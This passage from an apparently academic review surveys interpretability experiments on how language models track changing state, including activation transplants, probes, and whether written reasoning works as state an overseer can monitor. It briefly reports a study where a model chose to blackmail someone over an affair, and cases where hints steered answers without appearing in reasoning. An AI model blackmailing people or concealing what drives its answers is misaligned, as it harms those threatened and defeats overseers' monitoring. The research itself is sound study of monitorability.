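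The swap from C matters because of networks like the one in the last row, which combines the starting condition in A's text, "locked", with the number of toggles from the other history. It answers "unlocked" with B's single toggle and "locked" with C's zero toggles. Its answer therefore changes when the two histories end in the same state and stays the same when they end in different states. This shows that the activations hold a fact about the text and not a sufficient state. The C test is not enough alone, because a network that never used the activations would also pass it.

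A thorough test would also check the model's commands, because Mouseli and Moayedi found that a model's answers and commands can depend on different parts of the prompt. Swapping the condition of beta.log should not affect gamma.log. Researchers have used similar swaps to study how language models track objects and count.

The result of a swap also depends on how much the researcher replaces. Replacing every cached activation would make any transformer answer as if it had read B, because nothing from A would remain. The same is true of replacing a recurrent network's whole hidden state, so for these networks the swap from C is more informative than the swap from B. Replacing too little could miss a state that is spread over several layers, as in the second machine that Shai and colleagues studied. A swap that has no effect is therefore evidence against one proposed location, but it does not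 rule out a state elsewhere.

### The triviality objection

Causal abstraction lets the researcher choose how to translate activations into variables, and a sufficiently flexible translation can make almost any algorithm fit. Philosophers faced this problem decades ago. Early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if its states can be matched with the program's, and critics replied that such matches are too easy to find. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts to have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Causal abstraction has a similar requirement, but researchers still have to specify which groupings of activations count as parts.

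An example in Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper shows how much this choice matters. In a second, hypothetical system for the four events, one unit, D₁, records whether the first two events are equal. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four events, and the output copies D₂. No unit compares the last two events. But if the researcher defines a new variable as "D₁ and D₂ agree", it is true exactly when the last two events are equal, and the system exactly matches the pairwise algorithm. However, changing the result for the first pair while keeping the other result fixed now means overwriting D₂, which already holds the answer.

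A similar trick would work on a language model whose activations preserve the whole history. A powerful translation could replay the events, output "unlocked", and find activations that produce any answer the algorithm requires. The translation would then be tracking the state itself, which is the same problem as when a nonlinear probe computes the board.

The usual reply is to limit the translation, for example to a few linear directions, and to test it on histories that were not used to choose it. A researcher can also try the same procedure on an untrained network and on rival algorithms. If they fit equally well, the result is weak evidence about the trained network. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which translations to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction. This seems the right standard for an overseer, since a description of a network is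 useful if it predicts what the network will do on new inputs.

However, researchers who allow only simple translations will sometimes reject a real state. Li and colleagues would have missed the board if they had used only linear probes for black and white, and a linear method would miss the beliefs in the hand-built network. Researchers who allow complicated translations risk finding states that are not there.

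### Conditions the network never meets

Swaps can also put a network into a condition that never occurs in normal use. Activations copied from another run have an advantage over vectors constructed by a researcher because the network really produces them, but their combination with the rest of the run may be new. In the lock test, A's text implies "unlocked" while the activations from B imply "locked", a conflict that no ordinary history contains. The network might respond through a normally inactive pathway, or later layers might undo the change, as they did in the experiments of Li and colleagues and Balcells and colleagues.

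Controls can show whether the disturbance itself causes the effect. The random beliefs that Balcells and colleagues inserted also disturbed the network, but did not move its predictions towards the target. In the lock test, the control is the swap from C, which creates a conflict between text and activations without changing the state. If the network still answers correctly after this swap, the conflict alone probably doesn't explain why a swap from B changes its answer. Researchers can also reduce the conflict by choosing histories that differ in only one event.

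Even with good controls, the test only measures which source the network follows when the record and the activations disagree. In normal use they agree, and the network may use both. A network that follows the record after a swap might still rely on the activations when the record is long or hard to read, so researchers would need to repeat the swaps on histories like those they expect the network to handle.

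## Intervention experiments on how language models track changes

The lock test is idealised, but researchers have run similar interventions on transformers that track rearranged objects, the contents of boxes and running counts. These networks use quite different methods, and in some cases knowing the method revealed errors that the usual tests had missed.

### A scan or a parity shortcut

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas trained transformers to follow rearrangements of three or five objects. The models read sequences of 100 rearrangements and had to give the current order after each one. Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 or started from random weights.

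The researchers made pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran a model on the altered sequence and, at one layer, overwrote the activations at the first few positions with those from the original. If the model's final answer changed to the answer for the original sequence, those positions held the information about the first rearrangement that the answer depended on. They repeated this at every layer, overwriting more and more positions.

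If the network uses a pairwise scan, the researchers would have to overwrite twice as many positions at each successive layer. With eight events, the information about the first event starts at position 1, and the copy that feeds the final answer is at position 2 after one round, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. If the network instead updated a running state step by step, the information would move only one position per layer.

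Some models showed the doubling pattern alone, and others combined it with a shortcut based on parity. No model showed the step-by-step pattern. Every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes to produce it, and the final order is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd rearrangements. A network can compute this in a few layers, which rules out half of the possible orders (60 out of 120 for five objects). It then uses a scan to identify the correct order among the rest.

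Li, Guo and Andreas could tell the two methods apart by choosing whether the altered event changed the parity of the final order. Both kinds of model showed the doubling pattern when the parity stayed the same, but only the models that used just a scan showed it when the parity changed. In the models with the shortcut, the parity had already reached the final position by about the third to fifth layer, so overwriting earlier positions in deeper layers moved the answer only part of the way, and the model gave orders with the wrong parity. Only the models with the shortcut had attention heads (separate units of attention within a layer) that attended mainly to odd rearrangements.

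The shortcut tended to make the models worse at long sequences. Models with and without it were accurate up to roughly the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly, but those that used only a scan usually stayed accurate on somewhat longer sequences. Past the point of failure, the models with the shortcut often still got the parity right when they got the order wrong. In a small experiment with five GPT-2 models, all five learned sequences of 25 events perfectly. The two that used only a scan could also handle 50 events, but the three with the shortcut could not.

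Which method a model learned depended partly on chance. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and changing only the order of the training data could change the result. Pythia models usually learned the scan if they had first trained on ordinary text and the shortcut if they had not. Models first trained to predict parity learned the shortcut, even pretrained Pythia models. An overseer therefore can't infer the method from the architecture and the task. Li, Guo and Andreas also caution that a network using a method must show the matching pattern, but that the pattern does not prove the network uses the method. They say they do not know whether language models use the same methods on ordinary text.

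Zhang and Li (2026) found in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* that a transformer may never get beyond a partial answer like parity. One of their tasks had 12 possible states, which fall into three classes of four. Between the 17th and the 100th event, a small transformer identified the right class 99.96% of the time but the right state only 24.98% of the time, about what it would get by guessing within the class. In most such models, shuffling the earlier events made little difference to the predictions. These networks merge histories that lead to different states, so the class is not a sufficient state. Longer training helped little. After five million updates, a transformer that tracked four objects was reliable for only the first nine events.

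The recurrent networks in the same study learned finer classes, and some learned to track the exact state. Zhang and Li swapped a few components of the hidden state between two runs of one such network, then gave both runs the same further events. The predictions followed the inserted class through those events, which is the result expected in the lock test for a network that carries its state forward.

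### Writing each state down

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2 to read a list of events and then write out the state after each one. In the main task, each state was one of the 60 orders of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. There were also 60 possible events, giving 3,600 combinations of old state and event, and exactly 60 of these lead to any given new state.

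They first looked for the parts of the network that compute the next state by replacing each part's output, one at a time, with its output from a run that led to a different state. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately using many units called neurons. The important parts were the first layer's feed-forward part at the position of the next event and the last few layers' feed-forward parts at the final position. Attention carried the event from one position to the other. The last layer's feed-forward part accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

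Many neurons in that last part responded to combinations that lead to the same state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90% of them to a state, although their threshold was lenient, and 15.5% matched a state's 60 combinations perfectly. They also compared the sets of neurons active after different histories, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The sets were almost identical when the histories led to the same state and almost entirely different when they didn't. The average score was 0.991 out of 1. This comparison measures the same two properties as Vafa and colleagues' compression and distinction scores, but inside the network.

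Changing the text gave the clearest evidence that the model acts from the written state. When the researchers replaced the last written state with a false one, accuracy on the next state fell from nearly 100% to 1.7%. Falsifying any of the earlier states had almost no effect. The model was therefore working from the last written state and the next event. An auditor could predict its next step from those two items, but could also expect one mistake to make every later step wrong.

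Training on examples with false states raised accuracy after a false entry to 89.6%. The correct state was still available in the activations one position earlier, where the network had computed it in order to output it. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to that position in the last layer, the correct next state almost disappeared from the activations. The extra training made the model more reliable but made its text less informative about its computation, because a reader would see a false state followed by a correct one, with no written correction in between.

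The state machine also stopped working on longer lists. A network trained on lists of up to 20 events got 99% of sequences right at 20 events, 53% at 23, 9% at 25 and none at 30, while an LSTM got them all right. A mechanism that needs only the last state and the next event should work at any length, but this transformer also has to find the next event in the original list, and it may have learned to do that only for the positions it saw in training. Zhang and colleagues do not establish the cause. Their study covers only GPT-2 models and abstract rearrangements.

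### Looking back for a name

Language models usually read about events in ordinary sentences, before the question about them appears. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, handles such stories. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

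The model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. At the word "coffee", the activations hold labels for the second character and the second container, which together work like an address. After the model processes the question, the activations at the final token hold matching labels. Attention uses these to find the address and retrieve the label "second drink", and a second lookup uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these lookups a lookback.

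An interchange intervention showed that the model holds a label for the answer, such as "first drink", before it holds the word itself. The researchers wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activations at the final token into the original run. At layers after 56, this changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases. At layers 34 to 52, it changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both stories. The copied activations contained the label "first drink", and the model used it to look up the drink in the original story.

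The model seems to use another lookback when the story says that one character can see the other. It leaves a label at that sentence and retrieves information about the observed character when it reaches the question. What this lookback retrieves is less certain, because stories with only two characters allow several explanations.

Lookbacks are a form of trace-based computation because they depend on the order in which things were mentioned, even if that order doesn't affect the answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that the model can also look for the group that contains the name in the question, or use a direct pointer to the answer. Neither kind of lookup is enough when later events change what an earlier sentence described.

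### Boxes and the "remove" tag

Tang and colleagues studied how models track such changes without special training for the task. They mainly used Meta's CodeLlama-13B (2023) and Llama-3.1-70B (2024). Each of their stories about objects in boxes starts with seven boxes and ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

The probes were trained on the final token, where the model is about to name an object. For objects the story had mentioned, probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On Garg's scale, where chance is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, the scores are about 20% for the locations of all objects and 80% for the contents of one box.

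The 90% figure somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because most objects are not in the box. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in it, and 57% of the objects they placed in it were there. Similar probes on the earlier sentences about each change did much worse. They found 29% of the objects, and 13% of their placements were correct. The contents of the box before the latest change were also no easier to read in earlier layers than the final contents. These results are the paper's evidence that the models gather the relevant information only once the question names a box.

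To add an object, the models use a lookback much like the one for the original contents. Removal is harder because the model has to avoid naming something the text mentions. Tang and colleagues found that the models mark a removed object with a tag that makes them less likely to name it later. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could detect from the activations at both "jar" and "2" that the jar had left Box 2. Erasing this information at "jar" often brought the jar back into the model's answer, but erasing it at "2" had no effect. The tag the model used therefore marked the jar as removed without specifying which box it had left.

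This error was invisible in the original test because no two boxes contained the same kind of object. If there is only one jar, removing it from everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from Box 2. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three situations in which the two would differ:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B failures | Llama-3.1-70B failures |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the story removes a hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
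| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the story removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The story removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The model fails here when it leaves out an object that is still in the box or has been put back in one. Only the first case is somewhat ambiguous, because a reader might think the writer had confused the boxes. An agent with this weakness might delete one of two files with the same name and then act as if both were gone.

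Erasing the tag at the best single layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of failures in the first two situations. It did so in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures in the third, where the model must also account for the peach being put back after it was removed. Llama's 50% success rate in that situation is based on only about three failures. These results confirm that the tag causes many of the errors, but erasing it does not give the models a correct way to track order.

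The models were also not very good at the task. When the prompt was only the story to complete, CodeLlama gave the exact contents at most 23% of the time, and Llama between 26% and 56%, depending on the number of changes to the box. With instructions added, CodeLlama was right at most 33% of the time, and Llama between 33% and 75%. With two examples, Llama was right between 57% and 91% of the time. A model that is better at the task might use a different method.

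### Counting identical items

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a string such as "a, a, a, a", a task with no names to look up. The total changes with every item but is not written anywhere in the string. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across release years, the median grew far more slowly than the models' context windows.

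The models failed abruptly, with accuracy typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths about a tenth as wide as the capacity. The limit also depended on how the string looked. One frontier model could count to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs. The separator should make no difference to a system that adds one for each item.

Dai and Fan then examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe could read the count from the final token at every depth they tested. Within the range where the models counted reliably, its best reading, rounded to a whole number, was right 69% to 96% of the time. Past that range, the reading in an early layer still rose with the true count, although more slowly and in one model hardly at all. In the last layer, the reading fell as the true count rose. The early layers kept some information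 about the size of the total, but the later layers did not turn it into a correct answer.

Even when the models counted correctly, their answers did not seem to depend on the count that the probe read at the final token. Changing the activations there so that the probe would read a different count almost never changed the answer. In three of the six models, raising the internal count by one at the item positions in the middle layers raised the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 on average. The other three models did not respond to this change, so they may store or read the count differently.

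### Transplanting a count or a set of locations

In the experiment closest to the lock test, Dai and Fan used two strings of different lengths, for example 20 and 30 items. They replaced the activations for the last 8 to 12 items of the shorter string with those from the end of the longer one, from an early layer upwards. They left the text of the shorter string in the context and added more items. If they added five, a model that carried the inserted count forward would answer 35, while one that counted the text again would answer 25.

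The answer matched the inserted count exactly in 10 of 13 cases for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b and 9 of 20 for Google's gemma-4-26b. Inserting activations from a string with the same count, the equivalent of inserting history C in the lock test, changed nothing. These models therefore seem to have kept a running count, at least some of the time. But in gpt-oss-20b, replacing only the last one, two or four items had no effect. The count was spread over a stretch of recent text, and the network computed the next value from all of it.

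Dai and Fan applied the same method to gemma-4-26b on a task with three to five objects in named locations and two swaps, each exchanging the contents of two locations. They made a second history in which only the first swap differed, then copied activations between the histories only at the second swap. The words there were identical in both histories, so any effect had to come from information in the activations about the earlier part of the history. They had dropped an earlier version of the experiment, in which the copied line itself differed, because the model then also misreported what that line said.

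After the transplant, the model gave the other history's location in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the number of objects and the kind of change. Without a real change, it gave that location by mistake 13% to 39% of the time. The gap between the two rates ranged from 8 to 40 percentage points across conditions. When asked what the first swap had been, the model still reported the real one every time, so the transplant had changed where the model placed the objects but not its access to the record. This is good evidence that the model was using some stored state, but it comes from one model and very short histories.

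### Why written reasoning undoes the transplant

Dai and Fan repeated the object experiment with the model's written reasoning switched on, using 40 histories in which the transplant had changed the immediate answer. One reply ran out of space, and 38 of the other 39 gave the correct location.

The model wrote out the starting locations in its reasoning and then applied both swaps in order. The transplant had altered activations but not the text of the history, so the model could still read everything it needed. When it answered, it could use the locations it had written down instead of the altered activations. The only visible effect of the transplant was that the reasoning was about 40% longer.

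With the same weights, gemma-4-26b therefore relied partly on a stored state when it answered immediately and went back to the trace when it reasoned first. A description of how a model tracks changes has to specify whether the model reasons before answering, as well as which model it is. An overseer who used the stored state to predict the immediate answer could still be wrong about the answer the model gives after reasoning.

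Reasoning helps much less with counting than with tracking swaps. Across 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, the median change in counting capacity from turning it on was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens. A line that describes a swap differs from other lines, so a model can write down the result of that swap and then find the next one. When the items are identical, a model that writes "37 so far" still has to find the 38th among dozens that look the same.

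This explanation fits another of Dai and Fan's results. One frontier model with a counting capacity of 89 could follow a chain of about 300 named links, and it applied 320 additions and subtractions to a running total without reaching its limit. However, the explanation concerns what the text allows, and individual models differed. Reasoning more than doubled the counting capacity of gpt-oss-120b but lowered that of gemma-4-26b by 40%.

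Models also often gave counts that their visible reasoning had not produced. In 434 of the 697 wrong attempts that Dai and Fan examined, the final number did not follow from that reasoning. In a correct attempt, one model stopped counting at 93 and then answered 198 without further work.

Dai and Fan suggest that this ability to keep a total silently may matter for long tasks. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlated with the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, even after they controlled for general capability. But adding counting capacity did not reliably improve forecasts of task length, and they do not claim that an agent needs to count well.

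### What decides whether a state forms

The tasks differ in what the models trained on and in what the record names:

| Task | Did training require each state? | What the events name | What the answer depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangements (Li, Guo and Andreas) | Yes | A rearrangement of positions | Net changes over stretches of the record, sometimes with parity |
| Rearrangements with written states (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, in the text | A rearrangement of positions | The last written state and the next event |
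| Boxes (Tang and colleagues) | No | Objects and boxes | Labels and tags, gathered at the question |
| Swaps (Dai and Fan) | No | Locations | Partly a state in recent activations, or the record after reasoning |
| Counting (Dai and Fan) | No | Nothing | In some models, a running count spread over recent items |

Training a transformer to give the correct state is not enough to make it carry that state forward. Li, Guo and Andreas trained models to give the correct state after every event, but the models still went back to the earlier events and combined them in pairs. Zhang and colleagues' models computed each new state from the previous one because the training format put the previous state in the text, where the early layers could use it. Recurrent networks did not need this format because their hidden state already passes from one event to the next.

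A stored state is probably less necessary when the record names the objects that change. Tang and colleagues suspect that this explains why their models did not combine changes layer by layer as Li, Guo and Andreas's did. The instruction "Remove the jar" identifies the jar, so a model can mark it immediately and work out the rest later. An instruction to swap two locations does not identify the objects that move. To find an object, the model has to know what was in each location before the swap, and gemma-4-26b showed signs of a stored state in this task.

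The methods also differed, since Tang and colleagues looked for the state of the whole world in one token at a time, while the transplants moved a dozen tokens together. Smaller transplants of the count had no effect, so probes on single tokens might have missed a state that was similarly spread out. The models were also several years apart. A fairer comparison would give one model the same sequence of changes twice, once with the objects named and once without, and use the same intervention both times.

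Whether a model can rebuild the state from the text seems to matter most when it has time to reason. When it can, as with the swaps, the stored state may affect only the immediate answer. Long runs of identical items don't let the model rebuild the state, so it has little besides the stored state to rely on, and its limit may be hard to see from outside. Most agent logs probably fall between these cases, with distinct entries for some events and long stretches of nearly identical lines for others.

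### Errors that a mechanism can predict

Tang and colleagues made the clearest prediction of this kind. They found a tag that did not depend on the box, worked out where it would give wrong answers, and then wrote tests for those cases. More stories from the original set would not have revealed the error, because they all had the property that hid it. Someone who knew only that CodeLlama often failed would have had no particular reason to test two boxes with the same object.

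The parity shortcut also predicts which mistakes to expect. Two orders that differ by a single swap always have opposite parity, so if a model gets the parity right but the order wrong, at least three objects must be out of place. A test that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers might therefore show a sudden loss of accuracy, and a checker that verified only the parity would miss every such error.

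After three or four swaps in Dai and Fan's experiments, gemma-4-26b always reported the last swap correctly, but when it answered immediately, it placed an object from that swap correctly in only 40% to 75% of cases. Asking an agent to repeat its most recent update is therefore a poor way for an overseer to check whether it is still tracking where things are.

Predictions based on a mechanism found in one model may be wrong for another. Tang and colleagues saw signs of the removal tag in both of their larger models, and the tag implied that both would lose track of a peach that left one box and then went into another. CodeLlama lost track in 62% of stories, but Llama did in only 1%. The researchers also found hints of a second, box-specific mechanism, which may partly explain the difference, but they could not trace how the models combine the two.

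## Experiments on written reasoning as a store of state

When Dai and Fan's model reasoned in writing before answering, transplanted activations stopped affecting its answers, because it could work from its own text. An overseer could read a state stored in written reasoning without decoding activations, but only if the model acts on what it has written and uses words in their ordinary sense.

### The whiteboard and the shifted numbers

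Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. In each interval, which corresponds to the model producing one token, the person can read the board and add one word. The person can make progress only by writing down intermediate results for later intervals. They will do some calculations mentally without writing them down, and may use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. The analogy illustrates the researchers' view that reasoning tokens serve as state and that readers are wrong to treat them as an explanation.

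Their second example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program can compute the sequence by reading the list so far and appending the next number. The list is the program's state, but it doesn't show the multiplications. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third could add 10 to everything it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads the list or reports an answer. All three programs report 42. A reader who assumed that the second list was complete, or that the third showed the actual values, would be wrong.

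### A text can be both

These examples show that a text can serve as a state without explaining anything, but they don't rule out a text that does both. Anyone who knows the rule for Catalan numbers can check the first list and predict its next entry. A note such as "beta.log was locked and the job toggled it once, so it is now unlocked" gives the state and a reason for it. Levy and colleagues leave open whether one text can do both well, but they expect some conflict because the words that best support the next computation may not be the ones that best describe it. They also suggest that training on human language may lead models to use words in roughly their usual sense.

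An observer can test whether a text has its ordinary meaning by predicting the next entry. Someone who took 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 at face value would expect 1,002 and would discover the mistake when the program produced 52. The observer can also change an entry and check the result. If 14 is replaced with 15 in the ordinary list, the next number should be 44.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, provide some evidence that different models use the words in the same way. They gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. As little as 20% of the reasoning helped a weaker model solve problems it had previously failed. Reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b even helped Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from another developer. Reasoning in a code private to the stronger model would not have helped the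 weaker one. But models trained on similar text may share habits that people do not, so this is weaker evidence that a person would read the reasoning correctly.

Levy and colleagues also count the whole text so far, including the prompt, as the state. This uses "state" in the weak sense that includes an entire history, so we cannot tell from their account whether a model acts from its reasoning or from the original record.

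### Cutting, corrupting and resampling reasoning

The first experiments on this question damaged the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding that cutting the reasoning short and forcing an early answer often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models. Tamera Lanham and colleagues also tested other changes to the reasoning that year. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) follows their approach by replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis or inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. An unchanged answer suggests that the model did not need the reasoning.

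Later work has made such results harder to interpret. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that when reasoning ended with a line such as "The answer is X", models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tended to follow that line instead of deriving the answer again from the steps. Corrupting a step but not the last line might therefore leave the answer unchanged, even if the model needed that step to write the line. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that some models answered correctly after corrupted reasoning even when the researchers had removed the question. These models had only the corrupted text to work from, so they had not ignored it and solved the problem from scratch.

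*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) slightly altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The changes did much more harm before the model had settled on an answer than afterwards, although the model often appeared to recheck its work in the later text.

These tests also make poor training targets. *CRoS* (2026) trained some models with a reward for changing their answers when reasoning steps were removed. These models wrote 316 to 350 tokens of reasoning on average, compared with 1,890 for models rewarded only for correct answers, and a smaller share of their steps was informative. Rewarding models for changing their answers after an inserted mistake reduced the share of reasoning texts with any self-correction from 18% to 12%.

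A newer method is resampling, in which researchers keep the reasoning up to some point and have the model write the rest many times. Bachmann and colleagues use it to estimate what they call the potential of a partial text c:

pot(c) = probability of a correct answer, given the problem and c

Each estimate typically used 128 continuations. The potential often jumped after a single difficult step and sometimes fell when the model pursued a bad idea. However, even an essential step, such as a long multiplication, leaves the potential unchanged if the model can reliably redo it. Resampling can therefore underrate routine calculations, such as updating a lock. This matters for interpreting *Thought Anchors* (2025), which found that sentences about plans and uncertainty affected answers more than sentences that carried out calculations.

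*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) compared resampling a model's reasoning with editing it by hand. In one scenario, the model could blackmail someone by threatening to expose an affair. Inserting handwritten sentences against blackmail, or sentences from other reasoning texts, had little effect on the decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The model often ignored or soon overrode text that it would not have written, so an edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the original text was unimportant.

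They also gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and selected cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it in its reasoning. They then moved the reasoning, a few sentences at a time, into a prompt with no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

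This seems a more realistic worry than the shifted numbers. The reasoning could pass on the hint's influence even if every sentence had its ordinary meaning, because the hint affected which considerations the model wrote down. A reader could follow the argument without knowing why the model made it.

### Writing reasoning and keeping it

In the file-lock task of Mouseli and Moayedi, the facts change while the agent works, which they usually don't in mathematics and multiple-choice problems. Three of the four files are logs, and the fourth, report.txt, must be locked at the end. The agent has up to eight turns and issues one command in each. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent can use a turn to check a lock. All observations and past commands stay in the prompt.

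Mouseli and Moayedi separated two possible benefits of reasoning. Writing it gives the model more computation before it acts, and keeping it gives later turns something to consult. By default, the chat software for their two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, has the model reason on every turn but then deletes the reasoning and keeps only the reply. They measured how often an attempt to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files:

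| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning written, only the command kept | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning written, the whole reply kept | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning written and kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Writing reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Also keeping that reasoning lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, which may be due to chance. The agent's success rate rose from 44% to about 75% and it moved more files, so it did not become safer by doing less.

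When the software keeps only the commands, no written conclusion about the locks carries over to the next turn. Qwen3-8B still did well, so it was probably working out the locks again from the record each turn and then acting on its conclusion. This is trace-based computation over the whole episode, although the reasoning serves as short-lived state within each turn.

Old reasoning was more useful in episodes of 16 turns with seven toggles, where keeping it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. The model also seems to have reused some of it in the shorter episodes, because it wrote about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn with the old reasoning in view, compared with about 8,300 without it.

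Keeping a model's earlier reasoning and replies also reduced violations when the model was not currently reasoning. In a test on 400 saved decisions, violations fell from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B, partly because the models attempted fewer moves. Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves of log files, compared with 67 when it reasoned from scratch without its earlier text.

### Notes that go out of date

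A note about a lock becomes wrong as soon as the job toggles that lock. Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 histories for each model in which an earlier reply correctly stated that a log file was unlocked. They continued each history in two ways, one of which included a new announcement that the job had toggled the file. The file was then locked, so moving it would break the rule. The table gives the number of histories in which the model moved it:

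| | File still unlocked | File now locked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no notes or reasoning | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, notes only | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, notes and new reasoning | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, notes only | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, notes and new reasoning | 40 | 1 |

With only its notes, Qwen3-8B made 31 unsafe moves out of 75, almost as many as the safe moves it made when the note was still true. It therefore used the note but, unlike a stateful agent, did not update it when the event arrived. New reasoning made both models respond much more to the toggle, and Qwen3.5-9B often checked the file before doing anything else.

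Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves when it reasoned. In every case, the job had also toggled the same file earlier, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In 11 cases, it did so even after writing that the job had toggled the file "again". Mouseli and Moayedi then labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, without giving any lock's value. In a fresh run, this halved the unsafe moves, from 26 to 13. The model had apparently been confusing separate events that the record described in the same words.

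### Acting on borrowed reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether reasoning helps simply by giving the model more tokens in which to compute. On 400 fixed histories, they replaced the reasoning with the same number of dots. Qwen3-8B committed violations in 49% of attempts without reasoning, 47% with the dots, and 6% with its own reasoning. These rates are higher than in full episodes because the experiment used selected decisions.

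An accurate table of every file's lock and location reduced the rate only to 32%. With the table, the model checked files in 18 of the 400 cases instead of 155 and tried to move them in 148 instead of 79, so the number of violations rose from 21 to 32. The table contained the state that the task required, but the model did not reliably use it to write a safe command.

Mouseli and Moayedi then ran a version of the lock test with text instead of activations. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started locked or unlocked, had the model reason about each history, and swapped the reasoning within each pair.

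Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of the 114 pairs when it used its own reasoning. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as many as the 45 in which it moved the unlocked file using its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the exchange. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history altered whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. The command therefore depended almost entirely on the reasoning, even though the record contradicting that reasoning was still in the prompt.

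Qwen3-8B behaved similarly when the job had toggled the file once, so that the current value no longer matched the initial one. It made 4 unsafe moves in 122 pairs with its own reasoning and 39 with the borrowed reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B seldom moved the file with either text, so swapping the reasoning made little difference here.

Another test changed only the words in the model's reasoning that stated whether a file was locked, such as "beta.log is locked". Only one pair showed a change in whether the model moved the file. In one edited text, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still included an instruction not to touch it, and the model left it alone. The command seems to have followed the plan at the end of the reasoning more than the facts listed before it.

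The facts may still have mattered, because the model had already written its plan when the researchers made the edit. Resampling from the edited sentence would show whether a different fact leads to a different plan.

Macar and colleagues' warning about unnatural edits also applies to the exchange, since the borrowed reasoning came from another history. But they were mainly concerned that models ignore such text, and here the models followed it. The models also had to issue a command immediately after the borrowed text, so they could not write a correction first. In ordinary use, they might notice the contradiction while reasoning.

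### What a monitor can learn from each

When an agent reasons before each command, its current reasoning is the best guide to what it will do next. A monitor should check the agent's conclusion and plan against the record, as well as the stated facts, because the agent will probably act on its conclusion even if it is mistaken. Mouseli and Moayedi did not measure how accurately monitors would do this.

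Older notes are more useful for predicting what agents will do when they act without reasoning. If a note lists a file as unlocked and a later event locks it, the contradiction is a sign that a violation may follow. If the agent reasons afresh, the same note is mostly a record of its earlier conclusion.

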